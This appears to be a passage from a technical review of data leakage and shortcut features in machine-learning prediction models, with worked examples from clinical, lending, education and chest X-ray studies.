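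A doctor estimating a patient's risk of a heart attack over the next ten years should use an angina diagnosis if it is already on file, because angina often comes before a heart attack. A fair test would use people's records from a certain date and count the heart attacks that came later. The survey can't provide this because it collects all the answers at once. A respondent may have received the coronary diagnosis years before the heart attack or in hospital because of it, and the data don't distinguish the two cases.

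A screening programme looks for people with undiagnosed heart disease, so a coronary diagnosis is not a legitimate feature in a screening model, just as the use of blood-pressure drugs is not legitimate in a model for undiagnosed hypertension. Bin Tareaf and colleagues were therefore right to remove the diagnosis when they assessed models as screening tools.

Removing the column solves only part of the problem for screening, because the respondents who know they have heart disease are still in the data. Knowing this may have led them to get a recent check-up or to rate their general health as poor. Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that features such as the time since the last check-up still carry this kind of signal, and that other researchers could reasonably draw the tier boundaries differently. For example, their main tier keeps earlier stroke as a feature, and removing it lowered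 the models' AUROC by about a further 0.008.

The survey also doesn't identify the people a screening programme would most want to find. Every positive case is someone who survived a heart attack and knows about it. Anyone with an undiagnosed heart attack counts as a negative case, and anyone who died of one is missing. The AUROC of 0.84 is a better estimate than 0.89, but it still measures how well a model recognises people with a known history of heart attack. It could be too high or too low for people with undetected disease, and choosing different columns from this survey can't show which.

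Hospital records contain many more features that follow from an outcome, including drugs and diagnostic codes. Staff finalise these codes only after discharge, according to *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*.

### Administrative fields that change with the outcome

Institutions overwrite fields such as "currently enrolled" or "account open" when a person's status changes. Such a field looks like a simple fact about the person, and at prediction time it usually was. By the time a researcher extracts the data, however, its value may reflect the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

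Paz (2025), in *When Administrative Networks Fail*, encountered features that encoded the outcome while predicting which students would drop out of a civil engineering degree at a public university in Argentina. Using data on 1,343 students from 15 yearly cohorts, Paz tested whether knowing which students take courses and exams together improves predictions, since students with friends on a course may be less likely to leave. The models were meant to use only information from the first three semesters to predict whether a student would later leave without graduating. Paz had formalised this separation between the observation period and the outcome in an earlier paper, *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025).

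Despite these precautions, the first models had an F1 and AUROC of 1.00 in every fold. Paz considered this impossible for real students and searched for features with an unusually strong relation to the outcome. Two contained information from after the third semester. "Cursando" ("studying") showed whether a student was still enrolled. None of the students with a "yes" had dropped out, compared with 89.3% of those with a "no". "Egreso" showed whether a student had graduated. Together, the two fields determine the label, because a student who is no longer enrolled and hasn't graduated has, by the study's definition, dropped out.

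Paz used a stricter test than a random split, training the models on some cohorts and testing them on others to imitate a university that uses past students to predict outcomes for new ones. This still didn't expose the leak, because the university had updated both fields for every cohort before Paz obtained the data. In real use, nearly all students at the end of their third semester would be "studying" and none would have graduated, so the two fields would be almost useless for predicting who was going to leave.

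Paz found the leak because the score was perfect, but a slightly weaker leak might have escaped notice. If the data had included "Cursando" but not "Egreso", a rule that predicts dropout for everyone no longer enrolled would have had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.893, for an F1 of 0.94. A reader might well have believed that score, though it is high.

After removing both fields and retraining the models, Paz reported an F1 of 0.9411 and an AUROC of 0.9776. About 57% of the students dropped out, so predicting dropout for everyone would give an F1 of about 0.73. Adding the data on shared courses and exams lowered the scores slightly, to 0.9367 and 0.9768. Paz could make this comparison only after removing the leak, because the earlier scores were perfect and no added feature could have improved them.

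The corrected scores may still be too high. Paz's ranking of the model's most important features puts the date of a student's last activity first, with about three times the weight of the next feature, the date of the last re-enrolment. If the last activity means the last one in the first three semesters, the feature is legitimate and probably useful, since a student who has stopped turning up is likely to leave. But if the date comes from the student's complete record, it shows when dropouts disappeared and leaks the outcome in much the same way as "Cursando". Paz states that all features stop at the end of the third semester but doesn't discuss this one. The same rule failed to exclude the two discarded fields, so how the university fills in the date is worth checking before relying on an F1 of 0.94.

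Lenders' records pose the same problem on a larger scale, because a default leads to many entries about missed payments and recovered money. In the records of Bondora, a lender operating in Estonia, Finland and Spain, Liashkov and colleagues found 31 columns that the lender could have filled in only after granting the loan. Their earlier rule, which removed any column with an AUROC above 0.95 on its own, would have caught one of them. The other 30 together predicted defaults perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, because a model could combine the partial information in each column. The 46 features available at the time of application reached an AUROC of 0.768. Liashkov and colleagues therefore replaced the rule with a check of whether the lender could have known each column's value when scoring the application.

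It can be hard to tell from a column's name whether it encodes the outcome. In a dataset of loans to small businesses in the United States, one column is described as the term of the loan in months, which a lender knows when granting the loan. For loans that didn't run their full course, however, the column presumably contains the number of months until the borrower stopped paying. Liashkov and colleagues noticed that only 3.6% of the loans with a term divisible by 12 had ended in default, compared with 87.7% of the others, because loans that ran their full course had terms in whole years. The term itself had an AUROC of 0.881, below the old threshold of 0.95, and a yes/no feature for divisibility by 12 reached 0.932. In another set of loan records, a credit score was missing for exactly those borrowers who had defaulted, so a model could identify them just by checking whether the field was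 blank.

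## Features that record treatment and clinical decisions

Treatment-path features record what clinicians ordered, prescribed, coded or wrote. For example, a doctor who suspects a serious infection orders a blood culture, prescribes an antibiotic and writes a note, which the billing department later turns into codes. These features reflect what the staff knew or suspected as well as the patient's condition, so a model that uses them may predict what the staff already believe.

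Some of these features are leaky because staff enter them after prediction time. Others are recorded in time, but a model that uses them can be accurate without adding to what doctors already know. Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 patients, the disease is sepsis and the drug is an antibiotic that doctors prescribe, before the model runs, to anyone they suspect of having it. The drug flag's AUROC of 0.875 is then a fair estimate of its performance in use. But doctors would learn something new only from a warning about one of the 875 patients without the drug, 20 of whom will develop sepsis. The flag is blank for all 875, so its AUROC among them is 0.5.

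### Billing codes and deaths in hospital

Diagnostic codes are among the last entries in the record of a hospital stay, because trained coders assign them from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) after reading the signed notes. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (December 2025), Bashar Ramadan and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested how well these codes "predict" death in hospital. They describe a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. Early in the stay, the staff know only about the pain, but the final codes cover the whole sequence.

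The data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients between 2008 and 2019. Of these admissions, 8,417 (2.0%) ended in death. Ramadan and colleagues split the admissions by date, using 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, and kept patients from the training set out of the other two. This rules out the usual forms of split leakage. They gave three kinds of model only ICD codes, deliberately leaving out vital signs, laboratory values and drugs.

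| Model | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.976 | 0.973–0.980 |
| Random forest | 0.971 | 0.967–0.974 |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.973 | 0.968–0.977 |

The most important codes explain these scores. The random forest's top two features by Gini importance were, in order, "encounter for palliative care" and do-not-resuscitate status. Gini importance adds up how much a forest's splits on a feature reduce the mixing of labels. XGBoost's own measure ranked do-not-resuscitate status first and palliative care fourth. In the logistic regression, a palliative-care code multiplied the odds of death by 98, a code for cardiac arrest by 220 and a code for brain death by 113.

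A code for brain death is nearly equivalent to the outcome, death. Doctors and families usually choose palliative care or a do-not-resuscitate order because they expect the patient to die, so a model that relies on records of these decisions is reusing the doctors' prognosis.

Other codes are harder to interpret. The code for a superficial injury to the cornea was XGBoost's 17th most important feature. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such minor problems when a patient is stable. Their explanation is a guess, because the ranking doesn't show whether a code raises or lowers the predicted risk. Corneal injuries are a known complication of long sedation, so the code could instead indicate a sicker patient.

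Ramadan and colleagues didn't measure the inflation, which would require comparing their model with one that differed only in using codes available at prediction time, such as those from a patient's earlier admissions. They note that their scores beat those of published models that used many more features from the health record. This makes substantial inflation likely, but other teams built those models in other ways, so the difference in scores isn't an estimate of the inflation. Part of the 0.97 is also legitimate, since staff often know from the start that a patient has diabetes or a broken limb.

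Keeping only the diagnoses that American hospitals mark as present on admission does not reliably prevent leakage, because coders make that judgement in hindsight, after they have assigned the code. Ramadan and colleagues recommend going by the time the system stored an entry. They also want each paper to state where every class of variable came from and when it became available. Neither step works for the codes in MIMIC, which contains only the final list for each admission, without time stamps.

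Many researchers have used the codes anyway. Ramadan and colleagues searched Google Scholar for prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor MIMIC-III, sorted them by citations per year, and took the first 50 for each database. Of these 100 studies, 92 predicted an outcome during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used ICD codes as features, which the documentation of both databases warns against.

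The 40% figure applies to frequently cited studies of one hospital's data. Ramadan and colleagues suspect the problem is at least as common in private hospital data, but acknowledge they have no evidence. They also recorded only whether a study used the codes, so a model that added a diabetes code to dozens of laboratory values counts the same as one that relied on codes for cardiac arrest. The review therefore shows how common the practice is, but not how many of the 37 scores would fall noticeably without the codes.

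### Blood-pressure drugs as predictors of hypertension

Prescriptions are usually dated, which makes them easier to handle than billing codes, but a correctly dated prescription may still not belong in a model. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, used health records from almost the whole state of Maine to predict who would receive a first diagnosis of hypertension in the following year. They built the model from the 2013 records of 823,627 people and tested it on the 2014 records of 680,810 people. Its test AUROC was 0.870, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for earlier hypertension models. About half of the 41,329 people in its highest risk group received the diagnosis within a year.

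Of the model's 169 features, 98 were prescriptions. In their discussion, Ye and colleagues emphasised age, diabetes, heart disease and mental illness. In a letter to the same journal, *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) pointed to the ranking of features in an appendix. Five of the six most important features were the common blood-pressure drugs lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan.

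Ye and colleagues excluded everyone with an earlier recorded diagnosis of hypertension. But a person can take lisinopril for years without the diagnosis appearing in a given set of records. The letter argues that the model may have been identifying these people, and that each one counted as a correct prediction when a doctor finally entered the diagnosis code.

The dates in the study support this explanation. The records began in January 2013, so a patient treated since 2005 entered the training data as free of hypertension if nobody coded the diagnosis during 2013. The number of "new" cases in a single year is also suspiciously high, at 92,512 people (11.2%). In *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men*, 9.7% of 13,519 men developed hypertension over ten years. The populations differ, and the Australian study used the receipt of blood-pressure drugs as its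 label for new cases. Still, a yearly rate more than ten times as high is hard to explain by people newly developing hypertension.

The Australian model had an AUROC of 0.77 and the Maine model 0.870, but the difference doesn't measure the inflation in Maine, because the two models cover different people and different lengths of time. The drugs may also have some legitimate predictive value. Lisinopril, for example, treats heart failure too, so some of the people taking it may not have had hypertension.

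The prescriptions were recorded before the prediction, but, as in a model for undiagnosed hypertension, they don't suit the model's purpose. Ye and colleagues wanted to find people at high risk so that lifestyle changes or early treatment could prevent the disease, and it is too late to prevent hypertension in someone who already takes a blood-pressure drug for it. The letter asked them to report the AUROC without the drugs as features. The journal invited the study's corresponding author to reply but received no response.

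Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues measured the effect of a treatment-path feature in a different task. Using data on covid-19 patients in Mexico, they predicted admission to intensive care with and without a feature for mechanical ventilation. Patients usually go on a ventilator only after entering intensive care, so the feature leaks the outcome. Removing it lowered precision from 0.49 to 0.17 and the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64, a loss of nearly half the model's advantage over chance.

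### Cadence, perspective and applicability

The no-time-machine rule excludes the ventilator from the covid-19 model but allows the blood-pressure drugs in the hypertension model. In *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023) argue that clinical models need more than this rule. They propose judging features by the cadence, perspective and applicability of a model's predictions, and they describe some label leakage as appropriate. In their ordinary sense, the three terms cover when and how often the model makes a prediction, whether the prediction concerns a future event or one that may already have happened, and which patients and decisions it is meant for.

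An order for antibiotics can be a good or a bad feature depending on these three properties:

| Purpose of the model | Cadence | Perspective | Applicability | Is the antibiotic order a suitable feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn doctors of sepsis they have missed | Every few minutes | Ahead | Patients whom nobody is treating yet | No |
| Forecast demand for intensive-care beds | Every morning | Ahead | All current patients | Yes, if a doctor placed the order before the forecast |
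| Count last year's sepsis cases | Once, after discharge | Back | All former patients | Yes |

The last row can also include ICD codes, because a hospital comparing its sepsis cases across years runs the model long after coders have assigned them.

Cadence can matter even when no feature records treatment. *A case study on deep learning label leakage* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a model from Duke University's hospitals that predicts whether a child will develop sepsis within six hours. It had an AUROC of 0.936 on its test set and 0.937 on patients from a later period. The team then ran a silent trial, in which the model made predictions on current patients every 15 minutes but sent its alarms only to the developers. They expected about two alarms a day and got about 30. Almost every child in the emergency department set one off within an hour of arriving.

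The team had cut off the training records of children with sepsis at the moment they met the criteria, so these records averaged 39.6 hours, compared with 77.3 hours for children without sepsis. They had also padded short records with zeros to a standard length, and a later step in the model made the amount of padding detectable. The model learned to associate short records with sepsis. When the team removed that step and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.782.

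Testing on later patients hadn't exposed the fault because the developers had cut those patients' records in the same way and given the model each record all at once. In live use, the model received every record while the record was still short. Tang and colleagues caught the error in a silent trial, before the alarms reached any doctors, but a team that only publishes a retrospective score has no such trial in which to find it.

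### Antibiotics and the timing of sepsis

Researchers usually test a sepsis model on predictions made before the patient meets a formal definition of sepsis. Doctors often start treatment before that point, since American quality measures encourage early treatment and a doctor doesn't need to wait for every criterion before ordering antibiotics. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the start of antibiotics as an example of information that can reveal the condition to a model.

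Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much a model's performance depends on predictions made after doctors have acted. They studied the early Epic Sepsis Model in 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The model produces a score every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics. Kamran and colleagues treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors had recognised a possible case (lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). In 84.8% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

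The researchers then calculated the model's performance over three periods. An alert here means a score of six or more, the threshold the hospital used.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Precision of alerts | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

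The AUROC of 0.87 includes predictions made when the patient already had sepsis. The 0.62 is close to the 0.63 that outside researchers measured earlier. In the last row, precision is about the same as the share of all hospitalizations with sepsis, so a patient who triggered an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as one chosen at random.

Only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from the model's use of doctors' orders, because predicting earlier is also harder. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic facts and earlier visits, with no orders from the current stay. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If predicting earlier with less data also lowered the Epic model's AUROC by 0.09,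 its reliance on orders accounts for the remaining 0.06. The estimate is rough because the two models differ in other ways.

The scoring method may explain why the AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score from each hospitalization before the cut-off. For most patients with sepsis, the cut-off came within a day or two. For patients who had neither sepsis nor any of the four orders, it was presumably discharge, typically several days after admission. The highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few, which would rank patients without sepsis higher. If so, the 0.47 somewhat understates how well the model can rank patients at a given moment.

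The results for individual orders suggest that the model relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before a blood culture, which doctors often order because they strongly suspect sepsis, the AUROC was 0.53. For predictions made before fluids, it was 0.61, almost the same as with no restriction on treatment. The AUROC was also lower for predictions made before an order for either test (culture or lactate) than for those made before an order for either treatment, at 0.49 and 0.55 respectively. Part of that difference again reflects timing, because doctors tend to order the tests first.

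The study covers one hospital and one definition of sepsis, and an order is an imperfect sign of what a doctor thinks. Doctors give antibiotics and fluids for many reasons, so some of the excluded predictions could have been useful. Even so, the model did no better than chance on patients for whom doctors had ordered nothing, and a model meant to alert doctors to sepsis should do better than that.

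The choice of label adds a problem that removing antibiotics from the features wouldn't correct. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read short case descriptions and judged when to treat. Their treatment times differed from the onset times under Sepsis-3, a definition that many developers use as the label. If a doctor would treat at noon and Sepsis-3 puts the onset at 6 p.m., a warning at 3 p.m. counts as three hours early even though it comes three hours after the doctor would have started treatment.

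### The mere ordering of a test

A laboratory test adds to the record both its result and the fact that someone ordered it. Nurses rarely wake a patient at three in the morning to take blood unless someone is concerned, so a test at that hour suggests concern about the patient even if the result is normal.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well models can predict patient outcomes from this kind of information. They trained deep-learning models on three sets of features drawn from administrative data for 42.9 million hospital admissions. The smallest set contained only demographic data, the next added what the hospital knew at admission, and the largest added the charges from the first day. A charge shows that a clinician ordered a scan or a drug, but not what the scan showed or how the patient responded. With the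 first-day charges, the models reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a prolonged stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. Published models that used the full medical record did only slightly better.

Very sick patients have both abnormal results and many tests, so a model with the full record could reach an AUROC of 0.89 by using the results, the orders or both. The study doesn't show that such models rely only on clinicians' decisions, but it does show that an AUROC of 0.89 is no evidence that a model has detected anything the staff had missed. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model helps clinicians only if it contributes something new, rather than predicting the clinician's likely next step. A model that uses only orders and charges is therefore a good baseline. If adding blood pressure and laboratory values doesn't improve on it, the developers have little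 reason to claim that their model will add to what the staff know.

The charges are legitimate features for a prediction at the end of the first day if the hospital has entered them by then, but they leak information into a prediction made when the patient arrives, because nobody has ordered anything yet.

Leaving the test order out of the features doesn't fully hide it. If the data include lactate values, a model can use the blanks to identify patients who had no test. Filling the blanks with an average value helps only a little, because a decision tree can separate out the patients with exactly that value. For a model meant to detect missed disease, the safest features are those that staff record for everybody, such as age, temperature and pulse, because test results are most likely to be missing for the patients it is meant to find, whose illness no doctor has suspected.

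### Notes about comfort care

Clinical notes record the same decisions as codes and orders, but in free text, so developers can't remove them by deleting a column. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, review attempts to predict death in intensive care from the emotional tone of notes. They consider the main route of leakage to be language about decisions already taken. Notes written shortly before a death often mention comfort-focused care, limits on treatment or meetings with the family. Even "patient comfortable" can refer to care at the end of life. A model that learns these phrases can score very highly on old records by detecting that staff have stopped trying to prevent the death.

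The problem also arises outside mortality prediction. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* that models for planning hospital discharge can pick up traces of later clinical decisions in the notes, which makes their performance look better than it is.

Martin-Loeches and Cai recommend checking that every note was written before prediction time, then searching the notes for decisions made after it. They also want researchers to repeat the analysis without the final 24 and 48 hours of each stay. Real signs of deterioration are most likely to appear in the last day or two before a death, so a drop in the score after this cut reflects the loss of both leakage and real signal. Martin-Loeches and Cai treat the result as a bound on how much the end-of-life language contributes, and keep the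 uncut analysis as the main one. The cut can't be part of a working system, because nobody knows at the time that a patient is in the last 24 hours of the stay.

A note about comfort care that a doctor writes at noon is allowed under the time rule if the model runs at six in the evening, because the note is already available. It is still unsuitable for a model that warns of preventable deaths, because a warning would no longer change anything for that patient. Deleting mentions of comfort care from the text would leave the patient in the test set, where other signs of the decision, such as the end of routine blood tests, could still make the death easy to predict. It is better to exclude such patients from the evaluation from the moment of the decision.

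Clinical decisions can also enter the label. Some models predict "deterioration", which developers may define by an event such as the start of mechanical ventilation. If a doctor records concern in a note before starting ventilation, a model that reads the note is partly predicting the doctor's plan. Martin-Loeches and Cai prefer labels based on the patient's physical condition, such as a sustained fall in blood pressure, because writing a note can't cause such a change. If developers use a treatment as the label, they suggest also requiring a physical criterion.

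### When treatment-path features belong in a model

There is a good case for keeping many of these features, because clinicians' judgement is often right. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite a study of 303 critically ill patients in which doctors predicted who would die within six months with a C statistic (the same as AUROC for a yes/no outcome) of 0.76, or 0.90 when they felt confident. In another study, nurses' worry about patients on ordinary wards predicted deterioration with an AUROC of 0.81 by itself, and adding signs of worry to an early-warning score based on vital signs raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91. The worry came before the deterioration, so this gain is legitimate, and a developer who removed all traces of clinical judgement would lose it.

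The gain can also be small. In 27,477 intensive-care patients, adding the average tone of the nursing notes to a standard severity score raised the AUROC for predicting death within 30 days from 0.809 to only 0.819. The severity score already contained most of the predictive information in the tone.

Treatments also affect what measurements mean. A normal blood pressure is reassuring in an untreated patient but worrying in one who needs a continuous infusion to maintain it. A model without the infusion among its features would not distinguish the two patients. A prescription for a disease other than the one being predicted can also stand in for a missing diagnosis. Maine withheld mental-health diagnoses for privacy, so Ye and colleagues used prescriptions for depression, anxiety and schizophrenia in their place. Those drugs don't reveal that a person already has hypertension, so the objection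 to using lisinopril as a feature doesn't apply to them.

For some purposes it doesn't matter that the staff already know. A manager planning the next day's beds and nurses needs an accurate forecast, and orders placed by a hundred doctors are useful because no single person has seen them all. A doctor covering several wards at night may also benefit from a ranking of patients that reflects the day staff's concerns. But developers who claim that their model detects disease before clinicians do should report its score on patients for whom nobody has yet acted, as Kamran and colleagues did, as well as its score on all patients.

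A legitimate treatment-path feature still depends on clinicians behaving as they did in the training data. If a hospital starts giving antibiotics to every patient with a fever, an antibiotic order becomes a much weaker sign of sepsis. The same can happen if doctors start waiting for the model's alarm before they order anything. The feature is then still available at prediction time, but its relation to the disease has changed.

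## Shortcut features and how they differ from leaky ones

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the available data through a relation that doesn't hold where developers intend to use the model. Antibiotic orders become a shortcut feature if a model relies on them and the hospital's prescribing habits change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups many failures of this kind under one name and defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail in more demanding conditions, such as real use.

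"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" demonstrates the problem with a small neural network, a type of model that can learn directly from raw input such as pixels. The network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but could only guess when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned where stars appear rather than what they look like. Judging by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have worked on both the training pictures and ordinary test pictures, so a held-out score can't show which rule the network learned. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. If nearly all photographs of cows show grass, a model can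 still do well on a million of them by detecting grass.

### The difference between the two faults

Unlike a leaky feature, which is illegitimate for the task, a shortcut feature may have the right value at prediction time, but its relation to the label changes. Suppose hospital A supplied the data and the model will run at hospital B. A feature s is then a shortcut for predicting the label y if the model relies on it and

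P_A(y | s) ≠ P_B(y | s)

The same value of s means a different risk at hospital B. The scores follow the same pattern as for distribution shift, so a trial on new patients at hospital A would usually expose a leaky feature but not a shortcut. "Shift" refers to the change in the cases, and "shortcut" refers to the model's reliance on a relation that the change breaks.

A single column can involve both leakage and a shortcut. In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024), Lasko, Strobl and Stead describe the same problem as in the Siemens contest, where patient numbers revealed whether a case came from a mostly positive or a mostly negative source. They class this as an information leak, because a new patient's number would not reveal the source. But the number is a leaky stand-in for a shortcut feature, the source itself, which staff normally know at prediction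 time. If the number is deleted, a model may still be able to identify the source from other features, such as the grey levels in that contest.

### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York. They used X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, only for outside testing. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's pneumonia labels also included cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

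The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai had these scores:

| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The combined score is higher than the score at either hospital, although the images are the same. The reason is that AUROC compares pairs of cases and non-cases. Going by the overall pneumonia rates, about 73% of the pairs in the combined test consist of a Mount Sinai case and an NIH non-case. A model that recognises the hospital can rank these correctly without detecting pneumonia. Another 18% of pairs are within Mount Sinai, 7% are within NIH, and 2% are an NIH case with a Mount Sinai non-case. A model that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and did only as well within each hospital as the table shows, would have an AUROC of

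0.73 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.07 × 0.733 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.93

This almost exactly matches the actual score. Zech and colleagues also tested a ranking based only on the hospital's pneumonia rate, without the images, and it scored 0.861.

The combined score was therefore too high as a forecast for any single hospital, and the drop to 0.815 in Indiana doesn't mean that the network had become worse at recognising pneumonia. It did about as well there as within Mount Sinai, and better than networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756). These differences are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 cases.

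In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues tested whether a shortcut also makes a model worse elsewhere. They drew five sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varying each hospital's share of the cases.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC at these two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
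| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the label, the networks did better on the two training hospitals and worse in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise (the 95% interval for the balanced set runs from 0.645 to 0.819), but the pattern is what one would expect if networks learn to recognize the hospital at the expense of learning to recognize the disease.

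A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side.

### Covid-19 and the source of the X-ray

In the pneumonia study, each hospital had patients with and without the disease, but early covid-19 models often learned from data in which every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this arrangement in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020; *Nature Machine Intelligence* 2021). They used 408 positive X-rays from an online collection, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH. Networks trained on these data did very well on held-out images but lost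 half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same problem, so the network's complexity wasn't the cause. The drop also remained when they counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of covid-19 in the image. Training on the Spanish data, where the positive and negative images came from the same region but from different collections and periods, didn't prevent a large drop on the other data set either.

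To check what the networks relied on, the researchers swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and left the lungs unchanged. The model's predicted odds of covid-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect than the markers on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one.

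The marker is a shortcut feature because technicians place it on patients whether or not they have covid-19. The networks also used arrows that appeared in some of the published figures. The arrows are leaky features, since someone presumably drew them after the diagnosis to point out signs of the disease.

### Newer models and outside tests

Much recent work uses foundation models, large models that developers train once on many images and then adapt to narrower tasks. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 small images of tissue, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each image they found the 50 others that the model represented most similarly, and calculated

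R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Only Virchow2 had a value above 1, at 1.2. The other models' representations depended more on the centre, which affects how the tissue is stained and scanned, than on the cancer. This also led to wrong diagnoses. When a simple classifier based on Phikon-v2 chose the wrong cancer, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the image, compared with 20% expected by chance. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later evaluation of 20 such models, which found that none was fully robust, though those with more training data tended to do better.

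A representation that encodes which centre an image came from won't necessarily fail at a new centre, so developers still need to test it at one. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH X-rays. One had an average AUROC of 0.857 at NIH and 0.824 at Stanford on the findings the two datasets shared. On the findings NIH shared with two hospitals in Hanoi, its AUROC rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. This is probably because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from reports. Since label quality can also affect AUROC, the change between sites is a poor measure of how much a model relies on shortcuts.

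A high AUROC can also hide a failure. At Stanford, the same network still usually ranked patients with edema (fluid in the lungs) above those without it (AUROC above 0.82). But at the threshold chosen at NIH, it caught only 0.8% of patients with edema, compared with 42.4% at NIH. An outside test should therefore also report results at the threshold doctors would use.

A test at an outside hospital will not expose a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so part of a covid-19 model's outside score could come from such information. A more familiar shortcut is the chest drain, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so a model can detect the treatment instead of the condition. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026)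 cite an earlier network with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. For MedCLIP, a newer model trained on images and medical text, they measured 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

The smaller gap is weak evidence that MedCLIP relies less on drains. Software labelled the drains in images without pneumothorax, and it missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers inspected. The researchers also appear to have calculated each score within its own group. If every image in a group has a drain, the drain can't help a model rank those images, so this comparison could miss the main effect of the shortcut.

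### Models given only part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model that isn't given the information it should need. If it does well anyway, the data contain another way to predict the answer. The ranking by hospital in the pneumonia study is one such baseline, using only metadata.

A clear early example comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Poliak and colleagues and Gururangan and colleagues separately tested models that saw only the second sentence, called the hypothesis. Without the first sentence, a model shouldn't be able to do better than always choosing the most common answer, but these models did, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording. For example, an easy way to write a contradiction is to add "not".

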